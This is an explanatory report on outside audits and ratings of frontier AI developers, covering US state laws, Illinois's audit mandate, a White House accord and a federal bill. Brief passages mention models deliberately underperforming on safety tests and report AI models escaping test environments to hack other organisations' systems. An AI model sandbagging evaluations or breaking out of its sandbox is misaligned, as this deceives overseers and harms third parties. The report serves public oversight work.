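# Independent audits and public ratings of frontier AI developers

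## What audits, accreditation and ratings are meant to do

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. US state laws define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a large frontier developer as one whose corporate group also had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of what the public knows about the safety of these models comes from the developers, who run most of the tests, write the reports and decide when a model is fit for release. In an independent audit, outsiders would check a developer's claims and practices using information that the public cannot see. Public ratings are published grades that let people compare developers. Audits and ratings have long been used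 in other industries, for example to check company accounts and grade restaurant kitchens, but they are very new in AI.

### What developers know, and what they must publish

A developer knows things about its models that its customers, insurers and regulators do not, such as which tests it ran and then dropped, how hard its staff tried to break the safeguards, and what the model did in the months when only employees could use it. It also gains from looking safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a structural conflict of interest: a company racing for capability and market position also judges whether its own product is too risky to sell, and its safety staff come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. Even people acting in good faith can misjudge the risks. A close-knit team can talk itself out of its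 doubts, and engineers may fail to foresee what strangers will do with their system. Competition makes the problem worse, because when buyers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, the careless one can make the same claims while spending less. This argument about incentives does not depend on who makes it, though several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and so stand to gain from a market in audits.

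Lawmakers have so far responded mainly by requiring developers to publish information. California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's governor signed a first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a negotiated rewrite in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

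AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California law, shares most of its wording with the bill text from the New York State Senate. Under both laws, a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it secures unreleased models and how it manages risk from models that only its own staff use. The laws concern catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. With each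 new model, the developer must publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It must report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer that breaks these duties or its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations in New York.

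### Why publication alone falls short

Both laws let a developer redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided that it describes and justifies the redaction and keeps the full text for five years. This is sensible, because a complete account of how a company guards its models would help thieves. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of their biological and nuclear misuse scenarios for this reason. But readers of the published version cannot tell whether a redaction was necessary or merely convenient. Developers send their summaries of risk from internal use to the state offices in confidence, and both laws exempt these summaries from public-records requests.

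Other facts are public, but most people can learn very little from them. Suppose a developer reports that its model answered only a tenth of the questions on a test of dangerous biology. Whether that is reassuring depends on how many attempts the testers gave it, whether they had switched off the safeguards that make it refuse, whether the questions resemble anything a real attacker would need, and whether the model underperformed on purpose, which models can do and researchers now look for. A specialist with access to the raw results could settle most of these points in a few days, but a customer or legislator reading the summary could not settle any of them.

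Brundage and colleagues expect more to be hidden from the public in future, since developers may keep their riskiest systems in-house or offer them only to selected customers. They also accept that companies could publish much more than they do, and that outsiders who test public products find real problems. Publication also puts a claim in writing, so that somebody can check it later and a prosecutor can act if it was false.

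### One claim, four kinds of outsider

The phrase "independently tested" in a press release about a model could mean several things. Suppose a developer claims, "Our model weights are protected against theft." Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine what a model does, so anyone who copies them effectively has the model.

Suppose a developer hires a team of friendly hackers to spend two weeks trying to steal its model weights. They report that on the ninth day they reached the storage system through a contractor's laptop but could not move the file out. The result shows only what one team achieved in those two weeks. This exercise is an evaluation, a word that most often refers to a test of what a model can do or tends to do, though Brundage and colleagues use it for any activity that measures a model, a system or the organisation running it. *ABC's of Conformity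 Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, states that testing produces information about whether something meets a requirement but does not include an attestation, the formal statement that it does.

An auditor would first ask what the claim means, including whom the weights are protected against, because keeping out a careless employee is different from keeping out a foreign intelligence service. Brundage and colleagues complain that developers' claims about their safeguards are often too vague to verify. The auditor therefore needs a stated standard, for example that no single employee can copy the weights and that any bulk transfer sets off an alarm. They then read the access logs, interview the engineers, check whether anyone fixed the hole in the contractor's laptop, and look for copies of the weights that the hackers'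 contract left out of scope. The hackers' report is one input among several. The auditor then concludes that the developer met the standard over a certain period, or fell short of it in certain respects. The confidence this conclusion deserves is usually called the assurance level, and it depends on the auditor's access, time and methods.

An accreditor would assess the auditor and would not examine the developer's model weights. It would check whether the audit firm employs people who understand data-centre security, how the firm handles conflicts of interest, and whether it would reach the same verdict twice on the same evidence. Under the international definition, which Gaia-X's *Accreditation* reproduces, accreditation is a formal demonstration of "competence, impartiality and consistent operation". People also use the word for approval of the organisation under inspection, as when a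 private body accredits a hospital or a college. Auditors could be accredited without developers being accredited in this second sense.

Ratings are meant to let outsiders such as insurers and journalists compare developers quickly. A rater might read the safety frameworks of eight developers, send each a questionnaire, and give one developer a B for security and its closest rival a D. Raters today work almost entirely from public material, so they can grade only what a developer says about its security. A company with excellent security that publishes little about it could easily score below a company with poor security that publishes a lot.

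### The five jobs

Any system of outside checking must settle who writes the standard, approves the checkers, does the checking, publishes the results and punishes failures. The US federal government has long experience of dividing up these jobs. *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012), a recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), draws on programmes in which private bodies check imported food, children's products, medical devices and mobile phones in place of government inspectors.

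The standard comes first because its faults affect every later step. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. If the aim is electrical safety and the standard covers only the cord, a pot with a dangerous heating element will pass, even if the laboratory is honest. In AI, a standard might similarly cover the model that customers use but miss a stronger one that the developer runs only internally.

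ACUS recommends accreditation rules that require a high level of competence from checkers when the risks are high. It also recommends selection rules, such as a duty to disclose conflicts of interest or to change checkers after a set number of assessments, and rules on what checkers must do. The public should learn as much about a company's compliance as it would have learned from government inspectors, and in some cases the checker should send results directly to the agency rather than through the company. Agencies can punish companies that break the rules, and can suspend or remove checkers who do poor work. An institution that registers, inspects and can punish auditors is an auditor oversight body, and frontier AI does not yet have an established one.

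How government and private auditors should divide the work depends partly on who has the skills. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do the checking while government sets minimum requirements, supervises the auditors and penalises negligent work. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to match the pace of the industry, and that spreading the work avoids concentrating power over AI in a single institution. The argument is more about scale than ability, since government institutes in Britain and the United States have already tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. Government would still need money and expert staff to supervise private auditors. ACUS lists an agency's capacity for oversight, and the cost of it, among the things to settle before starting, and an agency whose staff cannot follow an audit will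 not notice if it is done badly.

Under the California and New York laws, the developer does the first job and most of the fourth, since it writes its own framework and publishes its own reports. The state attorneys general do the fifth, and in November 2026 New York's announced a dedicated AI unit for it, as reported in EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The laws provide little for the jobs in between. Neither provides for anyone to approve checkers, and both require the developer to describe its approach to using third parties without requiring it to use any. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, defends the general design, in which the state trusts companies to choose their own risk practices and disclose the evidence while public bodies verify their claims.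 But it also says that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

### Two standing dangers

The first danger is that auditors depend financially on the companies they audit. In the federal programmes that ACUS describes, the regulated company generally hires and pays its own auditor, an arrangement called "auditee pays". An auditor who finds many problems may lose the next contract to one who finds fewer. Even without corruption, a series of small judgements can favour the client, and Brundage and colleagues warn that audits can decay into rubber stamps as a result. AI evaluators also depend on developers for access to their models. Developers take part in outside evaluations voluntarily and can decline to share the next model, so even an evaluator funded by charitable grants has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Insurers, a fund administered by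 a regulator, or an industry-wide levy could pay for audits instead. Brundage and colleagues do not choose among these options because the evidence is sparse; the most useful evidence comes from audits of company accounts and from an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

The other danger is that the company under inspection writes the standard. According to an analysis of SB 53 for the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards", and developers need only explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. The law also penalises a developer for departing from its own framework, so every precise promise creates a legal risk. For example, a developer that promised that no single employee could ever copy its model weights would be in breach after one lapse, while one that promised only "security measures appropriate to the risk" would be almost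 impossible to find in breach. An auditor could honestly give the second developer a clean report.

There is a serious case for letting developers write the rules anyway. They hold much of the expertise, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues point out that early regulation in such a fast-moving field could lock in methods that do not work. The statutes also offer some protection against developers weakening their frameworks later. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days with a justification, so the change is at least public. New York goes slightly further than California on substance by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. Neither provision prevents a developer from publishing a weak framework in the first place.

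An earlier draft of SB 53 would have run into both dangers. According to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), the draft would have required each large developer, every year from 2030, to hire an independent auditor to report on whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol. The developer would have chosen the auditor, presumably paid for the audit, and written the protocol used to judge its compliance. The state's attorney general would have received a high-level summary, which the draft exempted from public-records requests. Legislators removed the clause before the bill passed, and Illinois later enacted a yearly audit requirement.

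## Illinois: a yearly audit required by law

On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, making Illinois the first US state to require yearly outside audits of frontier developers. The act, usually called SB 315, otherwise repeats most of what California and New York already require, such as safety frameworks, transparency reports and prompt notice of critical safety incidents. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, describes the audit as a step from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification.

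Law firms' summaries of the Act differ on small points. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) dates the signing to July 7, but Dougherty photographed the ceremony in Chicago on July 6 (*Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026), and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) also gives July 6. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the signing, has transparency reports starting in 2028. Under the enacted text, the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and only developers' framework and audit duties start later, on January 1, 2028.

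### Who must hire an auditor, and whom they may hire

The audit requirement applies to large frontier developers, which Illinois defines by the same thresholds of computing power and revenue as the other two states. Starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later, the developer must retain an outside auditor every year. The Illinois framework requirement begins on the same day, so an auditor who started work in early 2028 would have only a few weeks of conduct to judge under it, although California has required frameworks since January 2026. The Act does not specify the period an audit must cover or a deadline for finishing it.

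An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. A firm could therefore qualify by bringing in consultants, and the Act does not require those experts to lead the audit. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which the Act does not define.

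Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. A developer could not hire a testing start-up that it partly owns, and an audit firm could not hold shares in its client. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results, which rules out a bonus for a clean report. The auditor still faces the ordinary pressure to please the client that pays it. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an audit firm could sell the same developer consulting services. It also does not ban other conflicts of interest among the firm's staff. A lead auditor who worked for the developer until last year could apparently sign the report if the report disclosed the connection.

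### Access, reporting and penalties

The developer must give the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the full text of anything it published under the Act in redacted form. It may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises and forbidding them to take notes or keep copies. Such rules are reasonable because an audit firm's files on how several developers guard their models would be very attractive to thieves. But an auditor who can keep no notes will find it hard to compare this year's evidence with last year's, or to show anyone later how they reached their verdict. The Act mentions only "materials", but an auditor could argue that they also need to interview a company's staff and use its models to assess its controls. If the developer disagreed, nobody has the job of settling the dispute.

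The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10, the part of the Act that covers frameworks, transparency reports and the audit itself;
- any material deviations from Section 10, with an explanation, the rationale for them, and recommendations for better compliance;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including which senior people are responsible and what power they have;
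- a list of the people who worked on the audit;
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts that its staff have;
- the method of the audit and the nature of the information that the auditor reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The description of methods may be the most useful item for outsiders because it lets them estimate the assurance level, or how much confidence to place in the verdict.

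Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act. The developer makes the redactions itself, under the same rules as for its other published documents. It must keep the full report while a frontier model is in use and for five years afterwards.

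State officials can ask for the report, but the developer may redact their copy on the same grounds as the public one, so the Act entitles only the developer and its auditor to read the whole document. The Illinois General Assembly did not require anyone to give the state unredacted reports or auditors' working papers, but it exempted them from public-records requests if the state obtains them. It evidently expected the state to obtain some, perhaps during a lawsuit.

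Only the attorney general can sue under the Act. A developer that fails to have the audit done, fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. The maximum first penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, and a much smaller share for the largest developers, which earn many times that amount. An audit that documents a breach of the framework would give the attorney general the basis for a case, though an unfavourable audit is not itself an offence. The penalties apply only to developers, not to auditors who do careless or dishonest work.

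### What the auditor judges

The auditor judges whether the developer complied with Section 10. The routine checks are whether the framework covers the ten required topics, whether the developer reviewed it within the year, and whether the state received regular summaries of the risks from models used internally. A more demanding part of the section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. If a developer announced that its model gave no useful help with a biological weapon, but the raw records showed that the testers stopped after one afternoon, the auditor could report the announcement as misleading. The audit does not cover the deadlines for reporting incidents or the protections for whistleblowers, which are in other sections of the Act.

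How well a developer must control the risks depends on the framework it writes for itself. For example, two hypothetical companies, A and B, might both have models that can give expert-level help with biological weapons.

Company A's framework promises that senior staff will review the results of biological tests before each release and apply "safeguards proportionate to the risk". The staff meet for an hour and decide that a simple filter on users' questions is proportionate, although the company's own testers got past it in a day. The auditor reads the minutes, confirms that the filter is running, and finds the published summary of the tests brief but accurate, so Company A has substantially complied.

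Company B promises in its framework not to release such a model until an outside team has spent four weeks trying and failing to break its safeguards. After three weeks the team has found no way through, but a rival is about to launch, so the company releases the model. The auditor must report a material deviation, and the attorney general can seek a penalty. Company B's model is probably the safer of the two, but anyone comparing the audit summaries would conclude the opposite.

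A specialist could correct this impression by reading the two frameworks, which are public. The auditor could also help by pointing out, in the required assessment of internal controls, that Company A's staff approved a filter they knew to be weak. But the Act does not require the auditor to judge the framework's quality, and the recommendations it does require concern compliance. Illinois also left out the words "in detail", which New York used to try to get fuller descriptions from developers.

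Illinois auditors will not have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Bos (2026) made a well-known criticism of the audit in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, her testimony for the technology trade association NetChoice. She objected that no auditor could apply a ban on releasing models that pose "unreasonable catastrophic risk". Neither the enacted law nor the amendments of May 11 and May 19 contain such a ban, or the child-safety terms that she also attacked. The auditors' work is therefore more feasible than Bos feared, but a clean report is also much weaker evidence that a model is safe.

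### What the Act leaves open

Illinois has not assigned anyone to approve auditors. The emergency management agency receives incident reports, collects fees, keeps a public list of large frontier developers and writes a yearly report, but it does not check auditors' credentials or inspect their work. If a developer hired an unqualified firm or one with a conflict of interest, the attorney general could argue that the audit was not the one the Act requires and seek a penalty from the developer. That could happen only after the audit, and a court would first have to decide what "demonstrated competence" means.

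The developer picks its auditor, and can choose a new one every year or keep the same one indefinitely without giving a reason. The Act also has no rule about dismissing an auditor. Since the duty to publish begins only when the developer receives the report, a developer that disliked a draft could in principle end the contract and hire another firm. This would be much harder if auditors had to notify the state when a client dismissed them.

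The auditor does not have to report its findings to anyone but the client. ACUS, which advises federal agencies, suggested that in some programmes the assessor should report directly to the agency, but Illinois did not adopt this suggestion. An auditor who discovered an immediate danger would have to rely on the developer to report it. The whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They do not clearly extend to an audit firm's staff, whom the developer may bind to confidentiality.

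The phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" comes from the auditing of company accounts, where standards of that name govern how an auditor plans the work, gathers evidence and reports. Much of this would carry over to AI audits, but the standards would not cover how many attempts at breaking a safeguard make a fair test, or what evidence shows that nobody has copied a model's weights. Until someone writes standards for these questions, each auditor will have to answer them alone, and two honest auditors could reach different verdicts on the same company.

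The agency's first yearly report is due by January 1, 2029, a year after the audit duty begins. It must include any changes to the Act that the agency recommends, which will give lawmakers a chance to fill some of these gaps. Large developers already must pay fees to cover the cost of administering the Act, so the state could fund inspections of auditors the same way.

### How the clause survived

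The audit requirement was a late addition to the Illinois bill. In February 2026 State Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced SB 3312, an earlier *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), which had no audit clause. It followed California's law so closely that one passage still mentioned incident reports to "the State of California". On May 11 she filed the first *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the whole text of a dormant bill from 2025 and included a short audit clause. Schweikert (2026) reported in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that, at a committee hearing two days later, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing in the amendment to stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor.

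Edly-Allen answered him with a second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) on May 19, which contains the audit clause in its final form.

| | Draft of May 11 | Act as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Start of audits | 2027 | 2028 |
| Auditor's competence | No requirement beyond following "best practices" | Demonstrated competence and access to frontier safety expertise |
| Independence | The word "independent" only | No financial interests either way, no pay tied to results |
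| Failures to report | Any identified noncompliance | Material deviations |
| Contents of the report | Four items | Seven items |
| Deadline for publication | None | 30 days |
| State's copy of the report | Redactions only where federal law requires them | Redactions on the same grounds as the public copy |

The rewrite made the rules for auditors much stricter, but it also let developers withhold more from the state and reduced the range of failures that an auditor must report. Schweikert attributes the amendments to the emergency management agency, Senate Republicans, Anthropic and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, so it is unclear who wanted to limit the state's access. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 on May 21 and the House passed it by 110 to 0 on May 27. Curran became a co-sponsor of the bill.

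Similar clauses failed in California and New York. California's legislators dropped theirs before passing SB 53. According to *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, New York's legislators passed a similar audit requirement in the RAISE Act, but it disappeared during months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence. Latham & Watkins find no equivalent of the Illinois audit in the final New York law.

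The Illinois bill had the advantage of support from two of the companies it would regulate, OpenAI and Anthropic, which both testified in favour. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI wanted states to adopt nearly identical laws, creating a national standard without Congress, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism". The company had also recently embarrassed itself in Illinois. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* recounts that it had backed another bill there that would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophic harm. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, later said that supporting the whole bill had been an oversight and that OpenAI had never favoured the liability shield.

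In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, Edly-Allen argued that the state should act "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". She told senators that audits would make sure developers complied. Scott Wisor of Secure AI testified that three leading developers had found in their own evaluations that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. This is a strong reason for outsiders to check the developers' safeguards.

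The technology trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, as did some smaller companies. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups, told senators that audits would be an expensive burden for companies with few or no lawyers. But the audit requirement applies only to companies with $500 million in revenue, and a company with so few lawyers is very unlikely to have that much unless a large group owns it. Kudon's argument that a fixed threshold will cover more companies as the industry grows is stronger. He also complained that Illinois had broken the common pattern of the three state laws. But a developer doesn't have to write a different framework for the Illinois audit, since the auditor can check the one it already publishes for California.

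By contrast, Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab at the University of Pennsylvania, called the bill's requirements modest for a technology whose makers cannot reliably predict or control it. He asked whether such laws would lead to stronger ones or become the long-term norm.

### Are there enough qualified auditors?

Bos raised the most serious objection. She argued that developers would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards" or pay penalties. She pointed out that no body certifies or licenses AI safety auditors, and that the bill provided no way to establish one. She asked legislators to drop the clause, or to delay it until an independent study confirmed that auditors and standards existed. Ninia Linero of TechNet, another trade group, warned that private firms would make "highly subjective determinations" without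 national standards or certification.

State Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's chief sponsor in the House, replied that a working group had researched whether any companies could perform the audits. He told Capitol News Illinois, a nonprofit news service, that the group had found a growing number of small specialist firms, as well as large international accounting firms with the necessary capabilities, so the sponsors kept the clause.

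Bos is right that nobody certifies these auditors and that the Act does not change this. But "non-existent standards" goes too far, because an auditor can already check a developer's conduct against its published framework and its statements against its test records. Didech's answer is plausible, but being able to perform an audit is different from having done one. The small firms probably understand models better than formal audits, while the reverse is probably true of the accounting firms. The two could work together, since the Act allows auditors to contract for expertise.

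The problem looks more manageable because only a few companies train models of this size and earn this much. A few competent teams could audit all of them, and those teams had about 18 months to prepare when the Act was signed. But in such a small market, a specialist firm with two clients could lose half its income by offending one of them. The Act makes no exception for a developer that honestly cannot find a qualified auditor, but the attorney general decides whether to sue, and the penalty depends on the violation's severity. A developer that had searched in good faith would probably have little to fear in the first year.

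Bos also warned that the audit would drive AI companies out of Illinois. This is unlikely, because from 2027 any large frontier developer that deploys a model in the state must register with the agency, wherever its offices are. A company could avoid this only by giving up its Illinois customers.

### Complying through a federal rule

Section 17 of the Act allows a developer to follow a federal rule instead of the Illinois one. The emergency management agency, in consultation with the attorney general, must list on its website the federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that qualify. A developer can then declare that it will comply with the Act by following one of them. Illinois treats the developer as complying to the extent that it meets the federal standard. A developer that fails to meet that standard violates the Act.

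To qualify, the federal rule must require incident reporting at least as strict as Illinois's, though the reports need not go to Illinois. It must also address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way and require independent third-party audits that are substantially equivalent to the Act's or stricter.

The rewrite of May 19 added the condition about audits and made the clause much broader. In the Illinois General Assembly's draft of May 11, a federal rule could replace only the section on incident reporting, so there was little reason to compare the two on anything else. In the final version, a federal rule can replace the whole Act. Without the new condition, a developer could have avoided the audit by choosing a federal rule that required incident reports and risk assessments but no outside check. The condition lets a developer replace the Illinois audit only with a federal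 one, which would also have to cover the developer's incident reporting, a subject the Illinois audit leaves out.

The wording also seems to exclude voluntary federal schemes, however thorough, since the federal document must require the audit. Didech told WIRED that state laws like this one make federal legislation more likely. Section 17 would preserve the audit if the federal government added a weaker rule alongside the state's, but not if Congress overrode state law altogether.

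## The White House accord and federal proposals

No federal law requires frontier developers to hire outside auditors, but the Trump administration has asked them to promise to do so. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which each company should have an outsider check its safety controls. "Super intelligence" here means AI, because Trump ordered federal agencies to use the new term that same day. Some members of Congress want to make outside checks compulsory, and the sponsors of the most developed bill also want national rules to replace state rules.

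### What the six companies promised

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which mainly makes chips. The White House now lists SpaceX, xAI's parent company, instead of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both train large models.

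The text fits on one page. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
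- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the control teams and both sets of auditors and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The words about hacking respond to real incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar escapes, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The board committee is a sensible answer to such failures, because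 it would give a safety team somewhere else to take its findings if its managers ignored it.

The phrase "auditor or evaluator" is much looser. One company might give an audit firm a year to examine its access logs, monitoring and staff's response to alarms. Another might pay a testing company to attack a single model for two weeks, and both could say they had kept the promise.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them whether or not that happens. The accord creates no legal duties, and Trump called it "morally binding".

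### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3, officials and representatives of the six companies met and agreed on some, according to the White House statement described in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the companies must draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the same date. By January 31, 2027, they must have minimum internal standards for their controls. They also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's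 *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so they may settle the scope and price of an audit without knowing what it will measure. An auditor could help write the standards in January, but it would then be judging its own work. The first board meetings are also unlikely to have audit results to discuss, unless a company started its audit well before the deadline.

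The audits have no completion deadline, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. Neither the accord nor the new timetable specifies how often audits should take place, which models they should cover or what records the auditor may see. No rule governs who may conduct the audits, and the White House did not name any auditors when it announced the deadlines. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and the company does not have to share them with the government or the public.

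It is also unclear who would notice a broken promise. On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but he did not suggest any members (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). In October, he announced the closest equivalent so far, the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of federal officials chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It adopted its charter on October 15, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). That period ends in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the companies' last deadline.

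Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and similar problems. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the leaders' warning to companies that they would not tolerate late notification or "inadequate corrective action". But the leaders did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting. The task force could ask to see the audit reports, which would probably be the easiest way to make the accord more than a set of private contracts.

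### Government testing before release

The accord followed an executive order of June 2, 2026, on testing by the government itself. Trump gave officials 60 days to write a framework that would define which models qualify for review and let companies submit them up to 30 days before public release. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that participation was voluntary and that the order expressly ruled out a mandatory licence or permit.

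This testing is an evaluation rather than an audit. A government tester could learn in a month how much a model helps with a cyberattack and how easily its safeguards fail, but not whether the developer had properly monitored the model during the previous months of internal use, which an auditor under the accord ought to check.

Officials reviewed a draft of the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies on August 4, but the White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations, including the progressive Center for American Progress and the free-market Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to release the framework. They argued that a process known only to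 the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress needed to see it while writing its own rules. They also worried about the government's power to deny or restrict the public's access to a model.

There are good reasons to keep some of it secret. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them, and a description of the most worrying attacks might help an attacker. The letter's signatories accept that officials may need to withhold such portions. But these reasons don't justify hiding which models qualify, who tests them or what happens when a model does badly, because publishing that information would not reveal the tests.

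The process is also less voluntary than it looks. In June, the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market by imposing export controls, then worked with the company on security before the models became available again. That precedent gives developers a strong reason to accept an invitation to be tested. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls the current arrangement ad hoc and argues for mandatory vetting before release. Third Way also considers the $15 million budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models, too small for systematic work. The government would need a larger technical staff to interpret audits, whatever Congress decides about them.

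### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House with four co-sponsors on July 23, 2026, and it went to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

It grew out of their discussion draft for a broader Great American AI Act, which they released in June. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that draft would have had CAISI's director license "independent verification organizations", private bodies that check developers. OpenAI was lobbying for its own federal blueprint the same week. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes that blueprint as an attempt to codify recent and pending state laws.

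The FRONTIER Act would create two checks. Each large frontier developer would need an outside auditor to certify that it follows its own published framework, much as in Illinois, according to *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a supportive analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation. A smaller group of "very large" developers would also have to retain a verification organisation licensed and overseen by a federal under secretary. This verifier would continuously assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

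A verifier could conclude that the developer's framework was itself too weak, which would fill the largest gap in the Illinois audit. The under secretary could also take action against a verifier that approved poor frameworks to please its clients.

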